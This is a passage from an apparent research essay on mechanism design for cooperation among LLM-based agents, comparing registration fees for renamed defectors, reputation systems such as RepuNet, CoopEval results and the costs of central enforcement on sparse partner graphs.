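Separate agents also use a lot of tokens. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that one pass through 74 of the scenarios takes 3.4 billion tokens with an Opus 5 team that can communicate, and 5.4 billion for all the arrangements together. If that total includes the communicating team, the team uses at least 1.7 times as many tokens as the coordinator.

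### Returning under a new name

In most models an agent can't shed its record, but the owner of a software agent can delete it and register a copy within minutes. Suppose a defector's partners notice at once and refuse to deal with it again, and it returns in the next round under a new name with k new partners. It earns kb per round, while an honest agent earns k(b − c). To make this unprofitable, the registration fee for each new name must exceed kc. With c = 1, the fee must exceed 4 credits for an agent with four partners and 17 for one with seventeen. If partners take five rounds to notice, it must be five times as high.

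A sparse graph thus lowers the fee, but only because each new name gives access to fewer victims. If the graph has no vacancies, neither a returning defector nor an honest newcomer can find partners.

Records of past behaviour may encourage agents to change their names. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models new partners every round, along with information about each partner's past moves. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no history. Against partners that had just defected, they defected 80% to 100% of the time. A defector would therefore gain a lot from a new name with no history, and even a cooperator might gain something.

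The platform can attach records and deposits to the owner's verified account, so that creating a new agent doesn't clear the owner's record. This requires the platform to pay for verification and owners to give up some privacy.

### Reputation and central enforcement as alternatives

With a reputation system, agents can avoid defectors instead of fining them. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) built one such system, RepuNet, for 20 agents running GPT-4o mini. The agents start with no links. After each encounter, both agents rate themselves and each other, decide whether to keep the link, and may pass on gossip.

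| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy-saving programme | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| No gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| No reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

These are average cooperation rates in the last five rounds of five runs. With the full system, cooperators formed clusters and isolated defectors, so the agents themselves produced much of what an operator hopes to get from a sparse graph. Gossip added little, perhaps because it rarely carried warnings. In the energy-saving programme, about 90% of it was positive.

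*CoopEval* reports less encouraging results for reputation. Tewolde and colleagues tested six language models in four social dilemmas and told each model to maximise its own points. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulation in which users switch to the models that earn the most points.

| | Average payoff | After users switch |
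|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with records that include partners' partners | 0.23 | Not tested |
| New partners, with their own records only | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Same partners throughout | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator that plays for agents that delegate to it | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments that depend on behaviour | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Keeping the same partners worked much better than changing partners and consulting their records, which favours a fixed graph. Fixed partners also brought users to near-full cooperation when they could switch to any model on the list, so this result does not depend on the b/k discount.

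The two studies probably reached different conclusions about reputation because RepuNet's agents could drop a bad partner, while those in *CoopEval* had to play whoever they met. Ren and colleagues also gave some of RepuNet's agents a prosocial character.

Contracts are the closest of these mechanisms to central enforcement, since an agent that defects has to pay its partner a fine. They did best, but the experiment enforced them for free. A platform would have to pay for enforcement, so 0.80 overstates their net benefit.

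| Cost | Sparse graph with peer fines | Central enforcement | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine needed | More than c per deal, or less if agents copy their neighbours in the right way | More than c divided by the share of deals checked | None, if agents can refuse bad partners |
| Who pays to enforce | The defector's partners | The operator | Every agent that rates others |
| Delay | Low for the victim, but warnings may need several steps | One report, plus any queue | Until other agents read the new rating |
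| Lost value | The graph forbids some good deals | Little, unless all work must pass through the centre | Agents may avoid honest partners with poor ratings |
| New names | Each name reaches at most k victims | The operator can hold the owner's deposit | A clean record can be worth more than a good one |

The amount of checking can differ widely. If 100 agents have four partners each and deal with all of them every round, they make 200 deals per round. When defecting gains 1 and the fine is 3, an operator has to check 67 of those deals, just over a third. In RepuNet, both agents rate their partner, rate themselves and reconsider the link after every encounter, which would add up to 1,200 judgements. Partners on the sparse graph already know who cheated them, so their only extra work is imposing fines.

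With seventeen partners each, the agents would make 850 deals per round, and the operator would have to check 284. But if they made the same number of deals with seventeen partners as with four, the operator would have to check 67 in either case, and the sparse graph would not reduce its work.
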